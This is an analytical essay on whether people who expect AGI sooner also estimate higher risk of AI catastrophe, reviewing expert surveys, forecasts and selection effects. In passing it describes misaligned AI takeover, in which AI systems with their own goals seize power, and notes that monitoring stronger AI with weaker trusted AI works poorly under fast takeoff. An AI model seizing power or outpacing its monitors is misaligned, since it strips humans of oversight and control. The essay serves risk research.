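# Does expecting AGI sooner go with greater worry about AI catastrophe?

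## What the question asks and what a correlation can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most or all of the intellectual or economic work people do. There is no agreed test for it, so researchers who ask about it write their own definitions. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) quotes a definition under which HLMI exists once machines, without human help, can do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. This definition covers what machines could do, whether or not employers use them.

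Some researchers fear that AGI would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, gives the usual argument, which is that machines as capable as people would soon surpass them, and there is no reliable way to keep their goals in line with human goals. Others think the danger is remote.

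People also disagree about when AGI will come. A person's timeline is the date, or range of dates, by which they expect it, and a short timeline means an early date. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Other people expect AGI to take many decades or never come.

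It seems natural that people who expect AGI sooner would also worry more about AI catastrophe, and surveys can test whether they do. If they do, the correlation alone wouldn't show why. Expecting AGI soon could cause the worry, the worry could lead people to expect AGI sooner, or something else could cause both.

### Thinking a catastrophe likely and being afraid of it

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Worry is how concerned or afraid the person reports being. Pollsters often measure only worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure includes no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably answer "very concerned",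 because that is a high chance of everyone dying.

Psychologists have measured perceived likelihood and fear separately for more familiar dangers. Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, asked people how likely they were to get various illnesses and how fearful they were of getting them. In a pilot with 116 people, the correlation between the two answers ranged from about 0.2 for strep throat to about 0.5 for heart attack and, in one round, cancer. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Even at 0.5, perceived likelihood accounts for only a quarter of the variation in fear. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise, since people's answers to the same question two weeks apart correlated at only about 0.7.

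Studies disagree about how closely people's worry about a hazard follows the probability they assign to it. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between the two, even when both questions were about the same hazard. Baron and colleagues (2000), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 nonexperts, and concluded that probability judgments largely drove worry. Neither study was about AI, but together they are evidence against both reading answers about worry as risk estimates and treating the two as unrelated.

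The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a good first-person account of this gap for AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had taken the arguments seriously for years, but "at an emotional level, though, it didn't feel real". He could picture charred cities when he thought of nuclear war, but nothing very definite when he thought of AI risk. He met many others in the field who accepted the argument but still expected, at a gut level, that normal life would continue. People also fear events they consider unlikely. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) points to people who dread plane crashes they know to be very unlikely but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely.

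People can expect an AI catastrophe without making AI a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two. This doesn't show that they "don't care", since a voter can be frightened of AI and still put the cost of living first.

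Survey items can also combine these quantities. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved. It acknowledges that it cannot tell whether respondents who answered "extreme" thought a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous or both. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreeing expresses both a late date and a lack of worry, so the item cannot show whether the two go together.

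### How a deadline puts the timeline into the risk estimate

Even a question that asks for a probability can have the timeline hidden inside it. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, or given that it arrives in a particular year. If harm follows promptly after arrival, then:

risk by year T = the sum, over every year t up to T, of (chance that AGI arrives in year t) × (conditional risk for arrival in year t)

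Suppose two people both put conditional risk at 10%, whatever year AGI arrives. One gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other gives it 20%. Their risks by 2040 are 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% and 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If a survey asked only about catastrophe by 2040, the first person's answer would be four times the second's, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI is. Part of any correlation between timelines and "risk by year X" therefore comes from the wording of the question.

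The size of this effect depends on the deadline. If the deadline moves to 2100 and the same two people now give AGI a 98% and an 80% chance of arriving by then, their risks become 9.8% and 8%, and most of the gap disappears. The effect nearly vanishes among people who all expect AGI well before the deadline. It grows again if they expect harm to come long after AGI arrives, because a later arrival then pushes more of the harm past the deadline. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) similarly splits the risk from superintelligence this century into the chance that it arrives and the chance of catastrophe afterwards.

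Conditional risk can vary with the year AGI arrives. In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland published estimates in which the risk is lower the later AGI arrives. The last two columns below show the results of multiplying them out.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in the period | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
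| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 5.45% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 20.85% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 50.45% |

A second forecaster might accept every conditional risk in the table but expect AGI sooner, with a 50% chance in 2025–2030, 30% in 2030–2040, 15% in 2040–2060 and 5% later. This forecaster's risk by 2040 is 46.5%, more than double the 20.85% in the table. With no deadline, the risk is about 56%, compared with about 50% for the first forecaster. Only that roughly six-point difference reflects a belief that early AGI is more dangerous. Most of the gap at 2040 arises because the question counts only catastrophes by that year.

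The best remedy is to ask for conditional risk directly, but a person's conditional risk for a late date can differ from the risk they would give if they actually expected AGI late. A commenter on Lifland's post, who expected AGI soon, noticed that imagining its arrival in 2042 meant imagining why it had taken so long. Perhaps there had been a frightening accident, then a ban, and then a rogue state had built it anyway. The commenter thought such scenarios more dangerous than the ordinary slow progress that someone who expects AGI in 2042 has in mind.

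Existing surveys word their questions differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and say how good or bad its long-run effects would be, a conditional question with no date. It also asked for the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and one version of this question added "within the next 100 years". Someone who expects AGI in 150 years should answer close to zero to that version, however deadly they think AGI would be. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* made a similar complaint about individuals' published estimates. Carlsmith's covered only the years before 2070 and one type of scenario, while the philosopher Toby Ord's covered the next 100 years, although Ord thought AGI had a substantial chance of coming later.

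### Four causal patterns behind one correlation

Most of the evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that it compares people who answered at one time. When researchers correlate the year in which people expect AGI with their risk estimates, a negative correlation means that earlier dates go with higher risk estimates, because an earlier year is a smaller number. If they use the probability of AGI by a fixed year instead, the same pattern gives a positive correlation. Apart from the effect of the deadline, at least four things could produce this association.

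**The date causes the worry.** Someone who expects AGI soon may reason that researchers have less time to learn how to control it, so conditional risk ought to be higher. Lifland thought extra time would help technical work somewhat but was unsure that it would help governments and companies coordinate, which is why the conditional risks in the table fall only gently. A short timeline may also raise worry through feeling alone. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that feelings respond to how immediate a danger is, even when immediacy plays no part in a person's considered judgment of the risk. Worry might then rise while the risk estimate stays the same, so a study needs to measure both. The direct test is an experiment that gives a random half of the participants evidence that AGI is near, then compares their worry and conditional risk with those of the rest. It needs a manipulation check,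 which tests whether the evidence changed when participants expect AGI, because without that change the experiment cannot show the effect of expecting AGI sooner.

**Worry might make people expect AGI sooner**, which would be reverse causation. People judge risks partly by how they feel about them, a tendency that Slovic and Peters call the affect heuristic in *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), so a frightened person might think AGI is closer than a calm person would. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for floods, disease and other causes of death than people who had read happy ones. That supports the idea that mood can shift probability estimates, but it doesn't show that mood can shift a predicted date. To test this, an experimenter would have to make some people more afraid of AI without telling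 them anything about how fast it is advancing, and then ask when they expect AGI. Surveying the same people repeatedly would give weaker evidence. If their dates moved before their worry rose, reverse causation would look less likely, but the same news could have moved both at different speeds.

**A common cause can move both.** Mandel tracked forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2023 the median probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 had risen from 60% to 92%, and the estimated date of an AI catastrophe this century had moved from July 2050 to August 2038. ChatGPT impressed people and plausibly shifted both forecasts. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because expecting AGI sooner would move the catastrophe date earlier even without greater worry, and the group forecasting that date changed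 as it grew from 93 to 121 people.

Exposure to arguments could work in the same way as news. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean risk estimate among 89 people at a Harvard event rose from 50.5% beforehand to 56.9% afterwards. If a lecture also persuaded its audience that AGI was near, it would produce a correlation between the two beliefs even if neither had influenced the other. Researchers can check for this by measuring exposure and comparing people who have had similar amounts of it. Field, for instance, asked experts how well they knew various AI safety concepts. But this comparison accounts only for the common causes that researchers measure. An experiment that randomly assigns who is led to expect AGI sooner, or to worry more, also rules out the unmeasured ones.

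Survey results also depend on who answers. Before the Harvard event began, 57% of those 89 people already put the risk at 40% or higher, so they were hardly a cross-section of the public. Surveys of researchers have a milder version of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that they may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

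Selection can distort a correlation as well as an average, and in either direction. Suppose there are 400 people, 100 for each combination of expecting AGI early or late and estimating a high or low risk, so that dates and risk estimates are unrelated. Suppose also that people join an AI safety group if they expect AGI early or estimate a high risk, so only the 100 with late dates and low estimates stay out. Among members, half of those with early dates have high estimates, as do all of those with late dates, so a survey of the group would find that later dates go with higher risk estimates. Pooling can produce the opposite error. If a researcher combines a group with mostly early dates and high estimates with one that has mostly late dates and low estimates, the pooled data will show a negative correlation even when neither group shows one on its own. Researchers can guard against the first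 error by sampling the public at random, and against the second by reporting each group separately.

The evidence to compare with these patterns includes a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, a 2022 forecasting tournament and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. A study of Swedish adults and polls of Americans, including one Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023, cover the general public. A smaller number of experiments tried to directly change people's fear of AI or when they expect AGI.

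## AI safety leaders in 2026: a weak link between early dates and high risk

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who lead work on extinction risks, the organisers surveyed the attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) gives the February results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing, and for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopted it.

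The median date for AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The median risk estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and nine people gave 70% or more. The correlation between AGI year and risk was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates.

### How much a correlation of −0.25 tells us

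The figures in this paragraph and the next are calculations from the published results. Squaring the correlation of −0.25 gives about 0.06, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Multiplying 0.25 by the standard deviation of the risk estimates gives about 6 percentage points of extra risk for each standard deviation earlier that someone expects AGI. The organisers didn't publish the standard deviation of the dates, but the spread of the middle half suggests it is about four years. On average, someone who expected AGI in 2029 would therefore put the risk about 6 percentage points higher than someone who expected it in 2033, which is a small difference in a group whose estimates run from 5% to 95%.

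The correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only 59 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderately strong link to no link. Even this interval assumes that the 59 people are a random sample of some larger group, which they aren't.

The risk question's deadline of 2100 explains little of the correlation. Every respondent's date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, at least 55 years before the deadline. Two people whose dates are four years apart might differ by two or three percentage points on the chance that AGI arrives by 2100. If both think AGI would have a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe, that difference adds a point or less to the gap between their risk estimates.

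A bigger difficulty is that respondents interpreted the questions somewhat differently. The risk question didn't mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the side effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A third wouldn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The definition of AGI included physical work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer jobs. Inconsistencies like these usually weaken a correlation, so the link between respondents' beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be may be stronger than −0.25.

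Forecasts were also changing quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the three months since the group published its model. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If one forecaster can move his date by more than a year in three months, some of the four-year spread among the Summit's respondents may reflect only how recently each had revised their forecast.

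### A clearer split over resources

The organisers also asked whether people who work on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average for misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own seize power, was −0.14. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers describe this difference as more pronounced than the one in risk estimates.

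This may not be better evidence that early dates go with worry about AI, because a person can think a danger is large and still want to move money elsewhere. One respondent said their answers focused on which problems seemed most neglected. A commenter pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because some attendees may have been saying which fields should grow and others how to divide a fixed budget. Under a fixed budget, wanting more for one problem means wanting less for another. The most popular choice for more resources was preventing people from using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, which averaged +0.78.

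Timelines can change how useful people think a kind of work is without changing their estimate of the risk. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines* argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is less likely to succeed if AGI comes soon. The commenter therefore wanted more effort put into delaying AGI. Someone with that view might expect AGI by 2032, think a takeover very likely, and still vote for less alignment research. The split shows that timelines are related to priorities in this group, but it doesn't measure their estimates of conditional risk.

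### How selection could have changed the correlation

The Summit's respondents mostly gave dates within a few years of each other, so differences in dates couldn't account for much of the variation in their risk estimates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120, according to one commenter's reading of a published graph. If the dates in some wider population had a standard deviation of twelve years instead of four, and if each year earlier still went with about 1.5 points more risk and estimates scattered as widely around this trend, the correlation would be about −0.6, compared with −0.25 at the Summit. A wider population might not follow the same trend, but the Summit's weak correlation doesn't show that the link is weak among people who disagree more about dates.

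Selection on both beliefs at once is harder to correct for. It can create a link where none exists, as the earlier example of 400 people showed, and it can also hide, reverse or exaggerate a real one. In a new example, 120 of the 200 people who expect AGI early give high risk estimates, compared with 80 of the 200 who expect it late. The table shows what a survey of these people would find under two admission rules.

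| Who attends | High estimates among those with early dates | High estimates among those with late dates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Everyone with an early date or a high estimate, and a quarter of the rest | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| Everyone with both an early date and a high estimate, and a quarter of the rest | 120 of 140 (86%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

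The first rule, which is similar to the one in the earlier example, reverses the link. The second rule, which might describe a conference that favours people with a shared outlook, makes the link look much stronger than it is in the full population.

Both kinds of selection are plausible for the Summit. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* said that leaders in AI safety are bound to be more concerned than experts in general. They also thought that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to join the field, and that people worried mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a summit. Another commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared one cluster of views, which the commenter guessed made up about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. This commenter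 also complained that the reading list featured memos urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover, a priority that attendees then endorsed.

An organiser accepted that the group was heavily selected for its views but thought the memos influenced the answers less than the critic implied. The organiser argued that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, that many people would already have thought about the questions, and that many had probably answered before reading much. This is a reasonable defence of the answers about resources, though the organiser didn't have full data on when people had read what. It doesn't address the correlation, which depends on who was invited, who attended and who agreed to share their answers.

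A third commenter named several groups that might be missing, including academic machine learning researchers, people around the AI company Anthropic, and the movement to pause AI. An attendee replied that roughly half of these groups were decently represented. The correlation is calculated from 59 answers, so a few more people with unusual combinations of views, such as late dates and very high risk estimates, could noticeably change it.

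### Why AGI might be more dangerous if it comes soon

A well-informed person could link early dates to high risk without being influenced by fear. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that the risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower in the later scenarios, but it doesn't quantify that risk.

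Part of the argument is that safety research would have more time to grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has close ties to AI safety, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight more years. Forethought acknowledges that such a movement could die out or drift from its aims. Progress also tends to grow more slowly than funding. But researchers would also benefit from advances in other fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

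Governments and other institutions would also have longer to prepare. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, governments have adopted little AI, the United States has made no major public investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreements cover the most powerful systems. By 2035, officials would have had years of experience with AI at roughly today's level, though they might not have used that time well.

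Forethought also expects a later AGI to bring a slower takeoff, meaning that AI would take longer to go from matching people to far surpassing them. If each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AGI will arrive late and further progress will also be slow. If AGI comes early, progress afterwards is more likely to come mainly from better software, which AI could produce much faster than factories can produce chips. A slow takeoff matters because many safety plans rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones and help train them. These plans work less well if the stronger system is suddenly far more capable than the one monitoring it.

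In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem. The rate could rise as more people join the field and as it becomes clearer which techniques the first superintelligent systems will use, or fall once researchers have solved the easier problems. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, and they rest on judgment, not measurements of how much past research has reduced the risk.

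Lifland reached his numbers by asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe. He gave a 10% chance that alignment is fairly easy, a 20% chance that hard technical work solves it without much help from governance, and a 20% chance that technical work succeeds because governments or companies also slow AI down. Extra time makes little difference if alignment is easy. If success depends on technical work, extra time helps partly because the field can recruit more researchers. If a slowdown is also needed, extra time would probably bring more warning shots, meaning alarming but survivable accidents, but companies that care less about safety might have taken the lead by then. These mixed effects explain why his conditional risks change by only five points from one period to the next.

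Forecasters on Metaculus began answering the same question in October 2022, and their risk estimates seem to fall much more steeply as the arrival date gets later. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022) later showed what are apparently their combined estimates of existential risk: 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–2059 and 15% in the rest of the century. The question doesn't close until 2125, so the forecasters have little to gain by working hard on their answers.

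### Why AGI might be safer if it comes soon

Today's AI systems may be unusually easy to make safe because they learn first from huge amounts of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value. Forethought contrasts them with a hypothetical AI that learns from scratch by winning strategy games, which would have much less reason to understand human goals. If AGI arrives soon, developers will probably have built it with current methods, but if it takes decades, they may have switched to methods that are harder to control. Forethought calls this the most convincing argument against its view, but thinks the benefits of extra time are probably larger.

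Another argument that AGI could be safer if it comes early concerns who builds it and how much computing power they have. A 2023 forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, reconstructs the reasoning behind a public position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its authors didn't fully accept the argument but found it stronger than they had expected. At the time, only a handful of companies, all Western, were building the most advanced systems, and most of them acknowledged the danger. They might find it easier to agree on safety measures than a larger, more international group would later. *Are short timelines actually bad?* also calls it lucky that the leading companies respected safety as much as they did.

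The computing argument depends on overhang, the post's term for a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly apply to AI. If AI development stops while chips keep getting cheaper, the next large system could be far more capable than anything people have experience with. With steady progress, developers would use the computing power as it became available, so each system would be only somewhat more capable than the last. According to the post, a month of safety research is also worth more during takeoff than before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. On this view, reaching AGI sooner could be worthwhile if it made takeoff slower.

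One commenter replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the argument more bluntly. Its page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls racing ahead suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment. If that is right, a smoother path to AGI doesn't help much, since nobody would know how to use the extra months.

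Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AGI comes late, but according to the forum post, takeoff is likely to be slower if AGI comes early. Specifying why AGI is late resolves much of this disagreement. If the delay is because intelligence is hard to improve, takeoff will probably be slow, but if it is because governments banned large training runs for ten years, unused computing power may have built up and takeoff could be fast. Two people who both expect AGI in 2045 could therefore reasonably give different risks of catastrophe conditional on AGI.

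The Summit's question also covered dangers that may grow if AGI comes later, because the world would spend more years exposed to engineered pandemics and wars between great powers before advanced AI could help prevent them. The Forethought note gives two sets of rough estimates for the chance of such a catastrophe over about a century, assuming no AI takeover. One rises from 1.5% in the 2027 scenario to 4.5% in the 2045 scenario, and the other rises from 3% to 5%. These increases weaken the link between early dates and high risk, but they amount to only two or three percentage points over 18 years.

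Extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, follows a different pattern. The same two sets of estimates put its probability at about 20% and 24% for 2027, 14% and 20% for 2035, and 20% and 25% for 2045. In these estimates, the risk of a coup in the United States falls with time, but China becomes more likely to lead in AI, and the authors think concentrated power is more likely under Chinese leadership. A respondent who counted this outcome as human disempowerment might see the most danger in both very early and fairly late dates. A correlation coefficient would largely miss that nonlinear pattern.

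### How large a correlation these arguments would produce

We can use the published estimates to check whether a correlation of −0.25 is about what we should expect if people simply believe that extra time makes AGI safer. Suppose every Summit respondent thought conditional risk fell at the same rate with each year of delay, and that all their other disagreements about risk were unrelated to dates. The size of the correlation would then be that rate times the four-year spread in dates, divided by the 24-point spread in risk estimates. The table's rates for Lifland and Metaculus come from comparing arrival in the late 2020s with arrival in the 2030s.

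| Source of the rate | Fall in risk for each year of delay | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 0.7 points | −0.1 |
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | 1 point | −0.2 |
| Metaculus | 2.9 points | −0.5 |

The Summit's figure is well within this range, and its confidence interval is too wide to confidently rule out any of the three rates. So the survey is compatible with the simple explanation that respondents expect more danger when there is less time to prepare. It is equally compatible with worry leading people to expect AGI sooner, or with people getting both beliefs from the same colleagues and reading.

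Even if every respondent agreed with Lifland that later AGI is safer, the correlation would be only about −0.1, because they disagree so much about other things that affect the risk, such as how hard alignment is. A weak correlation across people therefore doesn't show that timelines matter little to each person's risk estimate.

The commenter on Lifland's thread who had imagined AGI arriving in 2042 also wrote that their overall probability of catastrophe would be below 50% if they shared the later timelines of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median at the time was 2040. This is only one person's account, and people can be wrong about what drives their beliefs. But asking each respondent for the risk at several arrival dates, as Lifland did, would separate the effect of the date from other disagreements far better than comparing 59 people who each gave one date and one risk estimate.

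## AI researchers: dates moved earlier and risk estimates did not rise

AI researchers are a much larger and more varied group than the people who lead AI safety work. AI Impacts surveyed 738 of them in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both sets of results in October 2025. The organisers invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues, two in 2022 and six in 2023, and about one in six took part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in *FAQ* (2025) that the invitations concealed the topic and offered payment so that people with strong views about AI risk would have little extra reason to respond.

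Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Respondents asked about the long-run effects of HLMI divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives the main results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and some from a similar 2016 survey.

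| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while their risk estimates stayed level or fell. The risk question assumes HLMI will exist and sets no deadline, so expecting it sooner would not by itself raise the estimates.

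Even if every researcher thought that early AGI is more dangerous, their mean risk estimate would probably have risen only slightly. Lifland's risk estimate is 45% if AGI arrives after 2060 and 50% if it arrives in 2040–2060, an increase of about a ninth. The same proportional increase would have raised the researchers' mean from 14% to about 16%, so the absence of a rise is weak evidence against a link. The mean fell by five points, so something other than the date must have lowered it.

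The mean probability of extremely bad outcomes may have fallen because researchers moved away from extreme answers in general, since the mean for extremely good outcomes fell slightly too. Another possible explanation is that only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If people who found the questions about catastrophe silly were more likely to give up, the 2022 mean would have been too high. There is little sign that the change of venues mattered, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest.

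The unchanged median is also less informative than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If a few more had done so, the median would have been 10% in 2022 and would have fallen to 5% in 2023.

The last row of the table shows the same pattern as the others. Support for more safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, when the average date for HLMI barely changed, but by only two points between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier. A shift in the average date therefore doesn't explain the rise in support before 2022.

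### Why group averages don't settle the question

None of this shows whether the researchers with the earliest dates are the most worried, because the averages are compatible with either answer. The two invented cases below illustrate this. Both have the real means of 14% and 9%, and in both the share of researchers who expect HLMI before 2050 rises from 30% to 50%.

| Average risk estimate among | Case A, 2022 | Case A, 2023 | Case B, 2022 | Case B, 2023 |
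|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who expect HLMI before 2050 | 21% | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Those who expect it later | 11% | 5% | 17% | 13% |
| Everyone | 14% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

In case A, people who expect AGI sooner are more worried in both years, by ten points in the first and eight in the second, while in case B they are less worried. In both cases, everyone's risk estimate fell for some reason unrelated to whether they expect AGI early or late. For instance, a year of using ChatGPT might have made advanced AI seem both closer and more manageable.

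Comparing different groups doesn't help much either. The research organisation Epoch AI described a group of people who had made forecasts about AI progress in 2025, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Their dates were much earlier and their risk estimates much higher than those of the 2023 researchers. But Epoch AI notes that this combination of views is fairly common in the AI safety community, so the forecasters may have picked up both beliefs there.

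### What the individual answers could show

The direct test is to correlate each researcher's date with their risk estimate. The main text of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* doesn't report this correlation, but anyone could calculate it from the anonymised responses to the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts has put online. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI and 2,704 gave probabilities for its long-run effects, so at least 1,640 must have done both. With that many people, a weak correlation would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, compared with about ±0.25 for the AI safety leaders at the 2026 Summit.

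AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and did the reverse for the other half. For HLMI, the first format produced a 50% date 17 years away and the second produced one 34 years away. Someone might therefore seem to have a late date only because of the format they received, so it would be better to calculate the correlation between dates and risk estimates separately for each half.

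The analysis also has to convert each person's three pairs of answers into a single date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each response involves judgment calls. A few extremely late fitted dates could dominate an ordinary correlation, and ranking respondents from earliest to latest would avoid that.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results. Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were coming soon, and that announcement was still the newest post on the group's blog in mid-April 2026. Researchers have since kept using the older data. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November, compares the answers of 241 language models with those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

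The published paper's one relevant finding about individuals is that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If thinking about AI risk raises these estimates and also leads people to expect HLMI sooner, it would be a common cause of high risk estimates and early dates. Worry could also lead people to think more about AI risk in the first place. Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts.

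In 2023, respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. If their risk estimates differ too, pooling the groups could distort the correlation between expected dates and worry, so analysts should also check it within each region.

### Field's survey and the statement that AGI is "too far away"

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and 111 AI experts (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

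*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 42% of the experts surveyed agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. The paper reports that agreement with this statement is highly correlated with other beliefs, and an appendix plots the correlations among all the beliefs surveyed, respondents' familiarity with various concepts, and their preferred dates for AGI. A diagram in the main text shows five statements selected for having the strongest correlations, and this statement isn't among them.

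These correlations are hard to interpret, however strong they are, because agreement combines expecting a late date with not being worried. An expert who expects AGI in 2100 but thinks preparations should start now will disagree, and so will one who expects it in 2030 and is frightened. An expert who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will be harmless has no good answer, because they are not worried, but for a different reason.

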